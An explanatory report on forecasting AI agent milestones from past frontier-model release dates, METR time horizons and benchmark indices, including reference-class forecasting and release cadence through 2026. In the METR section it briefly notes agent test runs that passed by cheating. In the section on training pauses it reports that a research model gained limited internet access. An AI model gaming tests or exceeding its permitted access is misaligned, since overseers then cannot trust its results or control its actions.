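# Forecasting AI agent milestones from the pace of past model releases

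## What does it mean to forecast agents from past model releases?

Forecasting AI agents from past model releases means using the release dates and measured abilities of existing language models to project when agents will reach a given level of ability. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used little more than release dates and public ratings of chatbots to predict how well agents would repair software in January 2026. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at the evaluation organisation METR extended the trend of earlier models and concluded that, if their results carried over to real work, within five years AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take a person a month. Both forecasts assume that the next few years of releases will resemble the last few.

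### Models, agents and milestones

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest measured ability at the time of its release. By itself, it only takes in and produces text, so it can discuss a computer program but cannot open the program's files or run it. An agent is a language model that can do these things because it has tools, such as a command line or browser. It works through a task in many steps with little human help. The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies the tools, memory and instructions. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a project for testing agents, describes scaffolds as prompts, tools and control logic.

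*Defining AI Agents* (2026) states that the word "agent" has no widely accepted definition. This report uses a meaning close to the one in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which requires an agent to plan, carry out tasks with several steps and uncertain outcomes, and act on an environment with little or no human oversight. A shared definition matters for forecasting because people who define the word differently can disagree about whether the same product fulfills a prediction.

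Suppose a user of an open-source calendar library reports that it gives the wrong weekday for some dates in leap years, and a maintainer passes the report to an agent. The scaffold that Pimpale and colleagues built gives the model a command line, a second window for running Python code, and a tool for viewing and editing files. The model issues a command to search the library, and the scaffold runs it and returns the output as text. The model then opens a likely file, changes a line and runs the library's tests. If one fails, it makes another change. Pimpale and colleagues capped each run at 50 messages and two million tokens (fragments of words). When the text grew too long for the model to take in, the scaffold deleted the oldest messages but kept the instructions.

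A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. SWE-bench Verified, which Pimpale and colleagues used, consists of real bug reports from open-source projects, and an agent's score is the share of them it resolves.

A capability milestone is a level of ability that someone wants to forecast the arrival of. Fixing a leap-year bug in a software library might take a programmer an hour, while rewriting the library to handle every calendar in use might take a month. One milestone that forecasters discuss is an agent that completes month-long software tasks with a 50% success rate. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of coding agents and the software business, measures such milestones in hours of skilled human work: 8 for a workday, 40 for a workweek, 167 for a workmonth and 2,000 for a workyear. An agent may take much less or much more than 167 hours to complete a workmonth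 task.

### The inside view and the outside view

One way to predict when agents will reach the month-long milestone is to study where today's agents go wrong on the calendar library, what their developers plan to fix, and how much computing power is on order. Another is to ignore those details and ask how quickly earlier models improved. In *Intuitive Prediction*, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) made the same distinction more generally, between "singular" and "distributional" information. A publisher's knowledge of a new novel's author, style and plot is singular, while knowledge of how novels sell in general is distributional. Kahneman and Tversky argued that people rely on singular information even when it is scanty and unreliable, and that this is perhaps the major error of intuitive prediction.

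Kahneman had encountered the error in his own work. In the 1970s he led a team writing a school textbook on judgment and decision making for Israel's Ministry of Education. *Beware the 'inside view'* recounts that after about a year he asked everyone to write down how long the draft would still take, and the answers clustered around two years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how comparable teams had fared. Fox said that about 40 percent had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also ranked the present team slightly below average, though his own estimate had been as hopeful as everyone else's. The book took eight more years. Kahneman called the team's estimates the inside view and an estimate based on comparable teams the outside view. He cautions that the accuracy of Fox's figures was "surely a fluke" and that a well-chosen class of cases shows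 only roughly where the answer lies.

The outside view need not throw away what is particular to a case. Kahneman and Tversky proposed starting from the average of the reference class, meaning a set of past cases similar enough to the new one for their record to be a guide, and moving toward the expert's own estimate only as far as the expert's past accuracy warrants. In their example, books of a certain type sell 4,000 copies on average and an editor expects a new one to sell 12,000. Given pairs of manuscripts, the editor can say which will sell better 80 percent of the time. Guessing would achieve 50 percent, so they rescale the 0.8 to run from zero for guesswork to one for perfection: 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The corrected forecast is

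4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

An editor with no skill should forecast 4,000 for every book. Kahneman and Tversky suggested the procedure, but said that nobody had yet evaluated it systematically.

Kahneman and Lovallo wrote in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. A decade later, the two described an experiment in which new college students expected, on average, to outperform 84 percent of their peers. Another group first answered questions about their own and their peers' entrance scores, and their expectations were 20 percent lower, which was still too high but more realistic.

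The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg brought the method to public budgets. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) reports that rail projects had cost on average 44.7 percent more than forecast and roads 20.4 percent more, with no improvement over 70 years of data. His remedy is to choose a class of similar finished projects, establish the distribution of their outcomes, and place the new project in that distribution. For British roads, the class held 172 projects. A planner willing to accept a 50 percent risk of overrun had to add 15 percent to the budget, and one willing to accept only a 20 percent risk had to add 32 percent. Reviewers of the planned Edinburgh Tram Line 2 were the first to apply such figures in practice. The promoters had estimated its cost at about £320 million, including allowances, but the reviewers found that the project needed a budget of £400 million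 to have an 80 percent chance of staying within it. *The Oxford Olympics Study 2016* (2016) reports that planners in the Netherlands, Hong Kong, Denmark and Switzerland were also using the method by 2016.

Agents fit this scheme less neatly than roads do. Flyvbjerg's class consists of finished projects, but a future milestone has no finished cases. Flyvbjerg concedes that a class is harder to choose for unfamiliar technologies, and that the outside view may miss unprecedented outcomes. Kahneman and Tversky suggested dealing with a lack of cases by comparing a different quantity. For development projects in different technologies, they suggested using percentage cost overruns, since the costs themselves can't be usefully compared. Similarly, forecasters who have no arrival dates for agents that can complete month-long tasks can use the record of how much ability each release, or each year,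 has added.

Extrapolating from past model releases is only loosely an outside view, because it projects the history of a single undertaking forward. Kahneman's team likewise extrapolated from the two chapters they had written, which was part of their mistake because the early chapters were easier than the later ones. For a stricter outside view, a forecaster would check how often trends of this kind, in any technology, have continued for as long as the forecast requires.

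### The reference class problem

Every case belongs to many classes. A publisher could compare a new book with others by the same author, on the same topic or of the same general type. Kahneman and Tversky noted that the largest class gives the best statistics but may be too mixed for a meaningful comparison. Flyvbjerg advises picking a class broad enough for statistics and narrow enough to be comparable, but this does not resolve the trade-off. A later guide to the method, *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), says that finding the right class takes "both art and science".

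Philosophers treat this as a problem about probability itself, because the probability of an event can change with how one classifies the event. In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), Alan Hájek argued that the classical, logical, propensity and subjectivist interpretations of probability face versions of this problem, which was usually thought to affect only those who define probability as frequency. A forecaster therefore cannot avoid it by calling the forecast just a degree of belief.

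For agents, the choice of reference class can change the forecast by a year or more. The next frontier model belongs to its developer's own family, to all frontier models since 2019, and to the more recent models that work through written reasoning before they answer. Kwa and colleagues found that the length of task that frontier models can complete half the time (their time horizon) had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. An agent with a time horizon of one workday would need 4.4 doublings to reach one workmonth, which is about 21 times as long. At seven months per doubling, that would take 31 months. If the models since 2024 gave a doubling time of four months, it would take less than 18. Either class is a reasonable choice, because the shorter record is closer to the present but has fewer cases.

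According to *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, scale mitigates the reference class problem when a statistical system makes many individual predictions at once, but statistical tools still cannot settle a single case. The arrival of the first month-long agent is a single case, so scale does not help in forecasting it.

### Three meanings of "pace"

The phrase "the pace of releases" has at least three meanings, and a forecast can go wrong simply by sliding between them.

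Forecasting agents from past model releases can mean basing the forecast on the time between named generations. A new generation begins when a developer changes the main version number, as OpenAI did when it went from GPT-4 to GPT-5. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, released in between, do not count. Because the developer chooses the number, this measure partly reflects naming decisions.

The pace of past releases can mean release cadence, the time between any two releases. By this measure, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 each count as much as GPT-5, however much each model improved on the last.

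Pace can also mean the ability gained per year. The forecaster plots each model's score against its release date and measures how fast the best scores rise. The result doesn't depend on what the models are called or how many are released. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places models tested on different benchmarks on one scale, found that the best models' ability was rising by 0.55 units a year, about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

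A simple identity connects cadence with yearly gain:

ability gained per year = releases per year × average gain per release.

Progress per year equals the number of releases per year times the average gain per release. If *N* releases over *T* years raise the best score by a total of *G*, then *G*/*T* = (*N*/*T*) × (*G*/*N*). A release's gain is how much it raises the best score so far, so a model that sets no record contributes zero. When ability grows by multiplying, as task length does, gains must be measured in doublings so that they add up to *G*.

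Imagine a field that changes its habits after the first year:

| | Releases per year | Average gain per release | Ability gained per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 4 | 3 points | 12 points |
| Second year | 8 | 1.5 points | 12 points |

Releases have doubled to eight a year, but ability still rises by 12 points a year. If the milestone is 36 points above the level at the end of the second year, it is three years away at that rate. A forecaster who counted eight releases a year but still assumed 3 points each would expect 24 points a year and put the milestone only a year and a half away. Counting generations can lead to the same mistake. If the developers used to change the main version number every 24 points and now change it every 12, generations arrive twice as often even though ability rises at the same rate.

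### What a usable class needs

The most obvious requirement is having enough cases, and any one model family has only a handful of named generations. Counting every release gives more, but when Pimpale and colleagues tested their forecasting methods on 38 past models, so few were at the frontier that they warned the measured errors were probably noisy. The 38 models also provide less information than 38 roads would. The costs of two roads built in different decades are largely independent, but successive models share methods, staff and often the same developer, so a single change in the field can shift many of them together.

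The gain also has to be measured in a unit that represents the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale. Percentage scores don't do this near the top. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the best models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, rose from about 44 percent in 2020 to over 86 percent by 2024. No model can gain another 42 points from there. Task length has no ceiling, but multiplying it by the same factor may not always represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-analysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

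Finally, whatever drove past gains has to continue and has to improve agents too. Pimpale and colleagues note that release date doesn't itself cause progress, and suggest that it predicts well because it stands in for better algorithms and larger training runs. If either slows or jumps, release date stops being a good stand-in, and the change can't be predicted from the trend line. An agent's results also depend on its scaffold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet resolved about 33 percent of the SWE-bench Verified bugs in Pimpale and colleagues' simple scaffold and 62.2 percent in the best public one. A record of model releases alone would not show this gain, because the model was the same.

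## How often have frontier models been released, and what sets the dates?

The longest series of named generations belongs to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

| Model | Release date | Days since previous generation | Ratio to previous gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 11 June 2018 | | |
| GPT-2 | 14 February 2019 | 248 | |
| GPT-3 | 28 May 2020 | 469 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 1,020 | 2.2 |
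| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 877 | 0.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 392 | 0.4 |

### The GPT-5 forecast

In early 2025, a commenter on an online forum noticed that the gaps between the first four GPT models had roughly doubled each time. The commenter calculated that this pattern would put GPT-5 at 20 September 2028 (exact doubling gives 13 October, about 2,040 days after GPT-4). GPT-5 came out more than three years before either date. The commenter did not trust the pattern, and noted in the same post that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had just promised the model within months.

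Four dates give three gaps, and three gaps give only two ratios. Many rules fit so few numbers tolerably well, and they lead to very different forecasts:

| Rule applied to the first three gaps | Next gap | Forecast for GPT-5 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the gaps | 579 days | 13 October 2024 | 298 days early |
| Same as the last gap | 1,020 days | 28 December 2025 | 143 days late |
| Straight line through the gaps | 1,351 days | 24 November 2026 | 474 days late |
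| Double the last gap | 2,040 days | 13 October 2028 | 1,163 days late |

The doubling rule fits the three known gaps most closely, yet it gives the worst forecast.

The pattern also depends on which release dates are used. OpenAI released only part of GPT-2 in February 2019 and held back the full model until 5 November. If GPT-2 is dated by its full release, the first three gaps are 512, 205 and 1,020 days, and they no longer double. The latest gap is just as uncertain, because it depends on which model counts as GPT-4's successor. The commenter thought that o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, deserved to count. OpenAI previewed it on 12 September 2024, 548 days after GPT-4. Another participant objected that the product OpenAI planned to call GPT-5 need not be the vastly larger model that the earlier numbering had led people to expect.

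Four release dates give three gaps, which is enough to estimate a loose range for the next one. If the gaps have no trend, the next is equally likely to be the shortest, second shortest, second longest or longest of the four. It then has a 50 percent chance of falling between the shortest and longest gaps so far, 248 and 1,020 days. The gaps before GPT-5 and GPT-6 both fell in that range. With five gaps on record, the chance rises to two in three, and the range for GPT-7 is May 2027 to June 2029, which is too wide for most people to plan around.

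### Shorter gaps since 2023

Counting every major release gives far more data. Segreto (2026), in *The Release Clock*, counted 67 flagship releases from seven developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot) between 14 March 2023 and 16 July 2026. Models that one developer launched on the same day counted once. The average number of days between releases fell steeply:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to 16 July |
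|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven developers | 38 | 29 | 14 | 8 |
| Anthropic | | 116 | 55 | 29 |
| OpenAI | | 103 | 52 | 35 |

Segreto describes the earlier pace of releases as 29 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4, but the two releases were 1,020 days apart, or about 33.5 months. The mistake does not affect the table, which starts with GPT-4.

The industry figure is so low partly because it merges several streams of releases. Release rates add up, so if developer *i* releases a model every *g*ᵢ days, the average gap *g* for all of them together is given by

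1/*g* = 1/*g*₁ + 1/*g*₂ + … + 1/*g*ₙ.

If three developers each release a model every 56 days, a new model appears every 19 days on average. With seven developers, one appears every 8 days, even though no developer has sped up. Segreto calls the industry-wide pace largely a composition effect and notes that adding four more developers would further shorten the gaps between releases.

Composition explains only part of the fall, though. The industry's annualized release rate rose from about 13 in 2024 to about 46 in 2026. Anthropic's rose from 3 to 13 and OpenAI's from 3.5 to 10, together accounting for about half of the increase. The rest came from the other five developers, as some began releasing frontier models and others released them more often.

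Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) list six launches from Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February to Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 June. The five gaps between them total 145 days and average 29, the same as Segreto's figure. That average leaves out the 73 days between Anthropic's last launch of 2025, on 24 November, and its first of 2026. Including that gap raises the average to 36 days. Both averages cover more than flagship models, because they include Sonnet, a cheaper tier below Opus.

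Segreto's 35-day average for OpenAI depends more on which releases are counted and how they are dated. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) lists GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February, GPT-5.3 Instant on 3 March, GPT-5.4 on 5 March and GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July. GPT-5.5 came out in April. Counting all five, and dating GPT-5.6 by its limited preview on 26 June, gives an average gap of 35 days. Leaving out GPT-5.3 Instant, a quick everyday model, and dating GPT-5.6 by its wider release on 9 July gives 51. An average gap depends only on the first date, the last date and the number of releases between them, so one doubtful entry can change it a lot.

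By December 2026 the two companies' release rates had diverged. After Segreto's count ended, Anthropic launched Opus 5 on 24 July, Fable 5.1 on 1 September, Opus 5.5 on 22 September, Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September, the small Haiku 5.5 on 7 October and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. That makes twelve launches since 5 February, one every 25 days, or every 29 days with the new-year wait included. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and two smaller GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, on 22 September, bringing its average gap since February to 38 days. (GPT-6.2 was in use by 24 November, when OpenAI published protein designs made with it.) Anthropic's average gap for 2026 is about half its 2025 figure, as Segreto's trend implied, while OpenAI's has fallen by only about a quarter. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also judged that OpenAI had fallen behind its rivals' pace.

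In *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 counted 14 flagship models from Anthropic and OpenAI in the first 265 days of 2026 and at least 28 from ten Chinese developers, or about one every six days overall. It credited Anthropic with eight, although Anthropic's notes list nine launches in that time. The outlet also reported a prediction by Emad Mostaque, founder of Stability AI, that models would arrive daily by early 2027. Segreto's extrapolation puts daily releases around 2029 or 2030 for the industry, 2031 for Anthropic alone and 2033 for OpenAI, but Segreto warns against relying on the extrapolation.

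### What sets a release date

Developers have commercial reasons to release models as soon as they can. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*, reports data from the web-hosting company Vercel on which models its customers use. Models had a half-life of about six weeks, and most traffic went to models less than two months old. A developer that takes three months to respond to a rival's release could lose much of this business, although Vercel's customers are mostly software teams and probably switch more readily than other buyers.

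Shared launch dates are only weak evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI are racing each other. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex came out on the same day in February 2026, and Opus 5.5 and the smaller GPT-6 models shared a date in September. But of the two companies' 16 launches up to that September day, 14 fell on a Tuesday or Thursday. With launches concentrated on those two weekdays, two or more shared dates would occur by chance about one time in eight.

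Much of the shortening in the gaps between releases since 2023 comes from companies releasing improvements in smaller steps, such as Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, instead of saving them up for a yearly flagship. Segreto argues that a company can make this switch only once, and that halving the gaps again would need a new cause, such as faster training or automated research. An article in 新智元 argues that automated research is already shortening the gaps, citing Anthropic's figures that the share of its AI research and development that Claude could lead by itself rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. Automated research may have contributed recently, but Anthropic's gaps had already halved between 2024 and 2025.

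A forecaster who asks when the next generation of models will arrive has to specify how generations are numbered. 9to5Mac's *OpenAI upgrading ChatGPT and Codex with new GPT-5.6 models in limited release* quotes OpenAI's explanation of the naming system it introduced with GPT-5.6, in which the number marks a model's generation and the words Sol, Terra and Luna mark tiers of capability. Under that system, GPT-5.6 was a new generation two months after GPT-5.5, whereas by main version numbers the next generation after GPT-5 was GPT-6.

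Safety concerns can delay a finished model or limit who may use it. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes several weeks spent looking for weaknesses in the model's safeguards before the preview. According to Techzine's *GPT-5.6 now widely available*, OpenAI limited the preview because of the US government's safety concerns. The wider release followed 13 days later. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add testing, because the model might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected computer systems. A limited set of organisations got the model first.

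Restricted access can make a model's release date ambiguous, as it did for Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too good at finding software vulnerabilities for public release, and from 7 April 2026 it gave access only to selected companies, to scan critical software. The public got a model of the same class 63 days later, on 9 June, when Anthropic launched Fable 5 with safeguards that pass queries on some topics to a weaker model. Anthropic suspended access three days later and restored it on 1 July, the date that *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) gives for Fable 5. The top model in this line therefore has three defensible release dates spread over 85 days, about three times Anthropic's average gap between releases. Anthropic has continued to offer a restricted version alongside the public one. *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*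 (Axios, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 went only to vetted partners when Fable 5.1 went on general sale.

Models with downloadable weights (the numbers a model learns in training) raise a similar problem. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) recommends recording four dates for each model: when it is announced, when hosted access starts, when its weights are released, and when a given kind of user can run it. The Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and offered hosted access the same day. It published the weights eleven days later but recommended at least 64 specialised chips to run them, so many people who could download the model could not run it.

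Frontier model releases nearly stopped in August 2026. OpenAI went 56 days without a major launch, and Anthropic went 39. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared the slowdown to a motor race under a caution flag and pointed to a White House plan to vet frontier models before wide release. Two weeks later, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came out within three days of each other, so the lull was not the start of a new trend.

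OpenAI also paused training twice. On 18 August 2026, it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for good results (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, August 2026). It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, November 2026). GPT-6 Sol and Luna still came out on 22 September, during the second pause. A pause in training doesn't stop a company from releasing finished models, so any effect on release dates would come later.

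### Models that stay inside the labs

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) states that frontier companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before any public release. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) gives Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 as apparent examples.

There are few precise figures for the lag between a model's training and its release. OpenAI finished GPT-4's pretraining, the long first stage of training on text, about seven months before releasing the model, according to Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in early 2025 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been trained nine to twelve months earlier. That implies a lag of two to five months if he meant the version released in June 2024, or six to nine months if he meant the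 October version. Developers spend part of this lag on further training and testing, so the model that staff could use at the start was not yet the one that customers received.

Developers hold some models back for months and never release others. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) pointed out that when OpenAI launched GPT-5, it was holding back for months a model that had performed at gold-medal level on problems from a leading mathematics competition. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) described an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos. Anthropic's staff used it heavily for coding and generating data, but the company called it one of many exploratory versions that it never intended to sell.

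The best evidence on the size of the gap comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment's appendix lists three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October, according to 新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026). The newest, Model 4, scored 178.6 on Anthropic's internal index of general ability, against 174.5 for Opus 5.5 and 172.5 for Mythos 5.1. Model 4's lead over Opus 5.5 was about twice Opus 5.5's lead over Mythos 5.1. These scores cover one company at one time, and METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

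The gap between when companies build models and when they release them may widen. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with researchers about what companies would do with models capable of AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models internal and only a fifth expected public release. Participants reasoned that a company could use such a model to speed up its own research, or keep the full model and sell a cheaper one trained on its outputs. They also said that the pressure to earn money, leaks, and a culture of boasting about new abilities could work against keeping models internal.

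A constant lag before release does little harm to a forecast of public releases, since every date shifts by the same amount, but a changing lag is harder to handle. If a developer held its models for two months at the start of a year and five months at the end, customers would see only nine months of its internal progress that year, and a trend fitted to public releases would understate the internal pace by a quarter. A forecast about month-long software tasks also has to specify whether internal use counts, because a developer could be using a capable agent for months before anyone else can buy it.

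## How is the rate at which agents improve measured?

Release dates show when models arrived but not how much better each one was, so forecasters also need a measure of ability that works for models released years apart. No ordinary benchmark can do this alone, because every 2019 model would have scored zero on one that challenges today's models. METR's time horizon avoids this problem by using tasks that take people from a second to more than a day. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks of different difficulty into one score.

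### Timing people and testing agents

METR's method starts with how long tasks take people. Kwa and colleagues put together 170 tasks from three sets. They wrote 66 themselves, each taking a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as choosing which of four files is most likely to contain a password. Another 97 come from a collection called HCAST and take from about a minute to around 30 hours. The last seven, from a set called RE-Bench, are machine learning research problems that take an expert about eight hours each. In the middle of the range, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes.

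METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as quickly as they could. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that these professionals had about five years of relevant experience on average and generally worked with the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long (the square root of 1 × 4), whereas an ordinary average would give two and a half. Failed attempts don't count, and only 286 of 558 timed attempts at HCAST tasks succeeded.

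METR then puts the model in a scaffold, adjusts the setup on a small separate set of tasks, and runs the agent on each test task six to eight times. Each run passes or fails. Successful runs typically take the agent several times less time than they took people, but only the human time counts toward the horizon. Reviewers look for runs that passed by cheating and rescore them. The process takes at least one to two weeks per model, and METR skips some models.

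### Fitting the curve

Agents fail more often on longer tasks. METR summarises the decline with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. METR (2026), in a March note on its modelling assumptions, gives a formula equivalent to

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *p* is the agent's chance of success and *t* is the time the task takes a person. The other two numbers, *h* and *β*, describe the agent. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope, *β*, sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer.

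The same formula is simpler in terms of odds: the odds of success are (*h*/*t*)^*β* to 1. Suppose an agent passes 80 percent of its attempts at one-hour tasks and 20 percent of its attempts at 16-hour tasks. Those are odds of 4 to 1 and 1 to 4, so

(*h*/1)^*β* = 4 and (*h*/16)^*β* = 1/4.

Dividing the first equation by the second gives 16^*β* = 16, so *β* = 1 and *h* = 4. The agent has a 50% time horizon of four hours and an 80% time horizon of one hour. Its odds of success halve each time the task length doubles. They are 2 to 1 at two hours, 1 to 1 at four hours and 1 to 2 at eight hours.

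For any agent, the 80% horizon equals *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*). Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons, which corresponds to a *β* of about 0.86.

Real results don't fit a curve exactly, so METR chooses the *h* and *β* that make the observed passes and failures most probable. It also gives less weight to tasks that resemble each other, so a family of 16 similar crossword tasks has as much influence as four unrelated tasks.

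A 50% horizon describes an agent's average success on tasks of that length, and its chances on individual tasks can vary widely. When METR tested GPT-5, whose horizon it then estimated at 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This spread makes "80% success" ambiguous. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* notes that it can mean an 80% chance on a task of average difficulty or an 80% chance on a task picked at random. The second meaning gives a shorter horizon, by about a factor of ten in the article's estimate, because a random pick may be a task the agent always fails.

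### From horizons to a doubling time

To get a rate of improvement, METR plots the horizons of record-setting models against their release dates and fits a straight line. The vertical axis is logarithmic, so each doubling takes up the same space and the slope gives the doubling time. With only two models, the calculation is

doubling time = days between releases ÷ log₂(later horizon ÷ earlier horizon).

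In January 2026, METR estimated a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. That is a 91-fold increase in 986 days, which is 6.5 doublings, or one every 151 days. METR also includes the record-setting models released in between when it fits its trend line, which gives a shorter doubling time of 131 days.

A straight line on this axis assumes that the doubling time stays constant. METR reports that for models from 2019 to March 2025, this fit the data much better than growth by a fixed number of minutes per year or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity by a fixed date. Curves that bend upward more gently are harder to rule out. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* refitted the data with several shapes and calculated when each would reach a one-month horizon. A constant doubling time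 gave September 2028, a power law January 2028 and a quadratic curve November 2027. All three fit the data so far, but their predicted dates spread further apart for longer horizons, from ten months for a one-month horizon to two and a half years for a 125-year horizon.

### Seven months, 131 days, 3.6 months

METR's published doubling times have become much shorter:

| Published | Task set | First models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
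|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Version 1, 170 tasks | 2019 | About 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| January 2026 | Version 1, 170 tasks | 2023 | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| January 2026 | Version 1.1, 228 tasks | 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| January 2026 | Version 1.1, 228 tasks | 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| January 2026 | Version 1.1, 228 tasks | 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 | TH2, with longer tasks | | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

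The growth figures follow from the doubling times. The 196-day figure uses version 1 horizons for the three oldest models, which METR did not retest.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* describes how METR changed its task set, adding 73 tasks, removing 15, revising 53, and raising the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The measured doubling time since 2023 fell by a fifth, from 165 days to 131, without any new model coming out, mostly because older models had shorter horizons on the new set and recent models had longer ones. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 percent. METR had no rigid rule for choosing tasks and thinks the new ones probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

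The starting year matters even more. Within version 1.1, moving it from 2019 to 2024 cuts the doubling time by more than half. Whether progress itself sped up in 2024 is a separate question. Anyone who quotes a METR doubling time should therefore also give the task set and starting year.

By early 2026 the best agents were close to the limit of what the test could measure. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. No task in version 1.1 was longer than 30 hours, so the test had few tasks that a stronger agent would fail. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

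METR updated its measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title also mentions the difficulty of measurement. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models including GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a workweek, and that the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months. Faisal compares this with about four months on the original chart, but the original figure was seven months. Four months is close to the later figure for models since 2023.

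The workweek figure is round and second-hand, but it can be checked against the earlier measurements. GPT-6 Astra came out 210 days after Opus 4.6. Starting from Opus 4.6's estimated 12 hours, the horizon would have grown in that time to 45 hours with a doubling time of 3.6 months, 36 hours with one of 131 days, and 25 hours with the long-run doubling time of 196 days. A workweek is 40 hours, which is closer to the results for the two faster rates. This is only weak evidence for them, because Opus 4.6's true horizon could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours. The comparison also can't show whether the doubling time shortened during 2026.

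### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Timing people on long tasks is slow and expensive. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, avoids this with its *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), which combines results from many existing benchmarks into a single scale.

The difficulty is that models from different years have rarely taken the same tests. The ECI handles this with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions at the same time. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, gives the equation as

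score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Epoch AI has the scores and looks for the values of *C*, *D* and *α* that fit all of them best.

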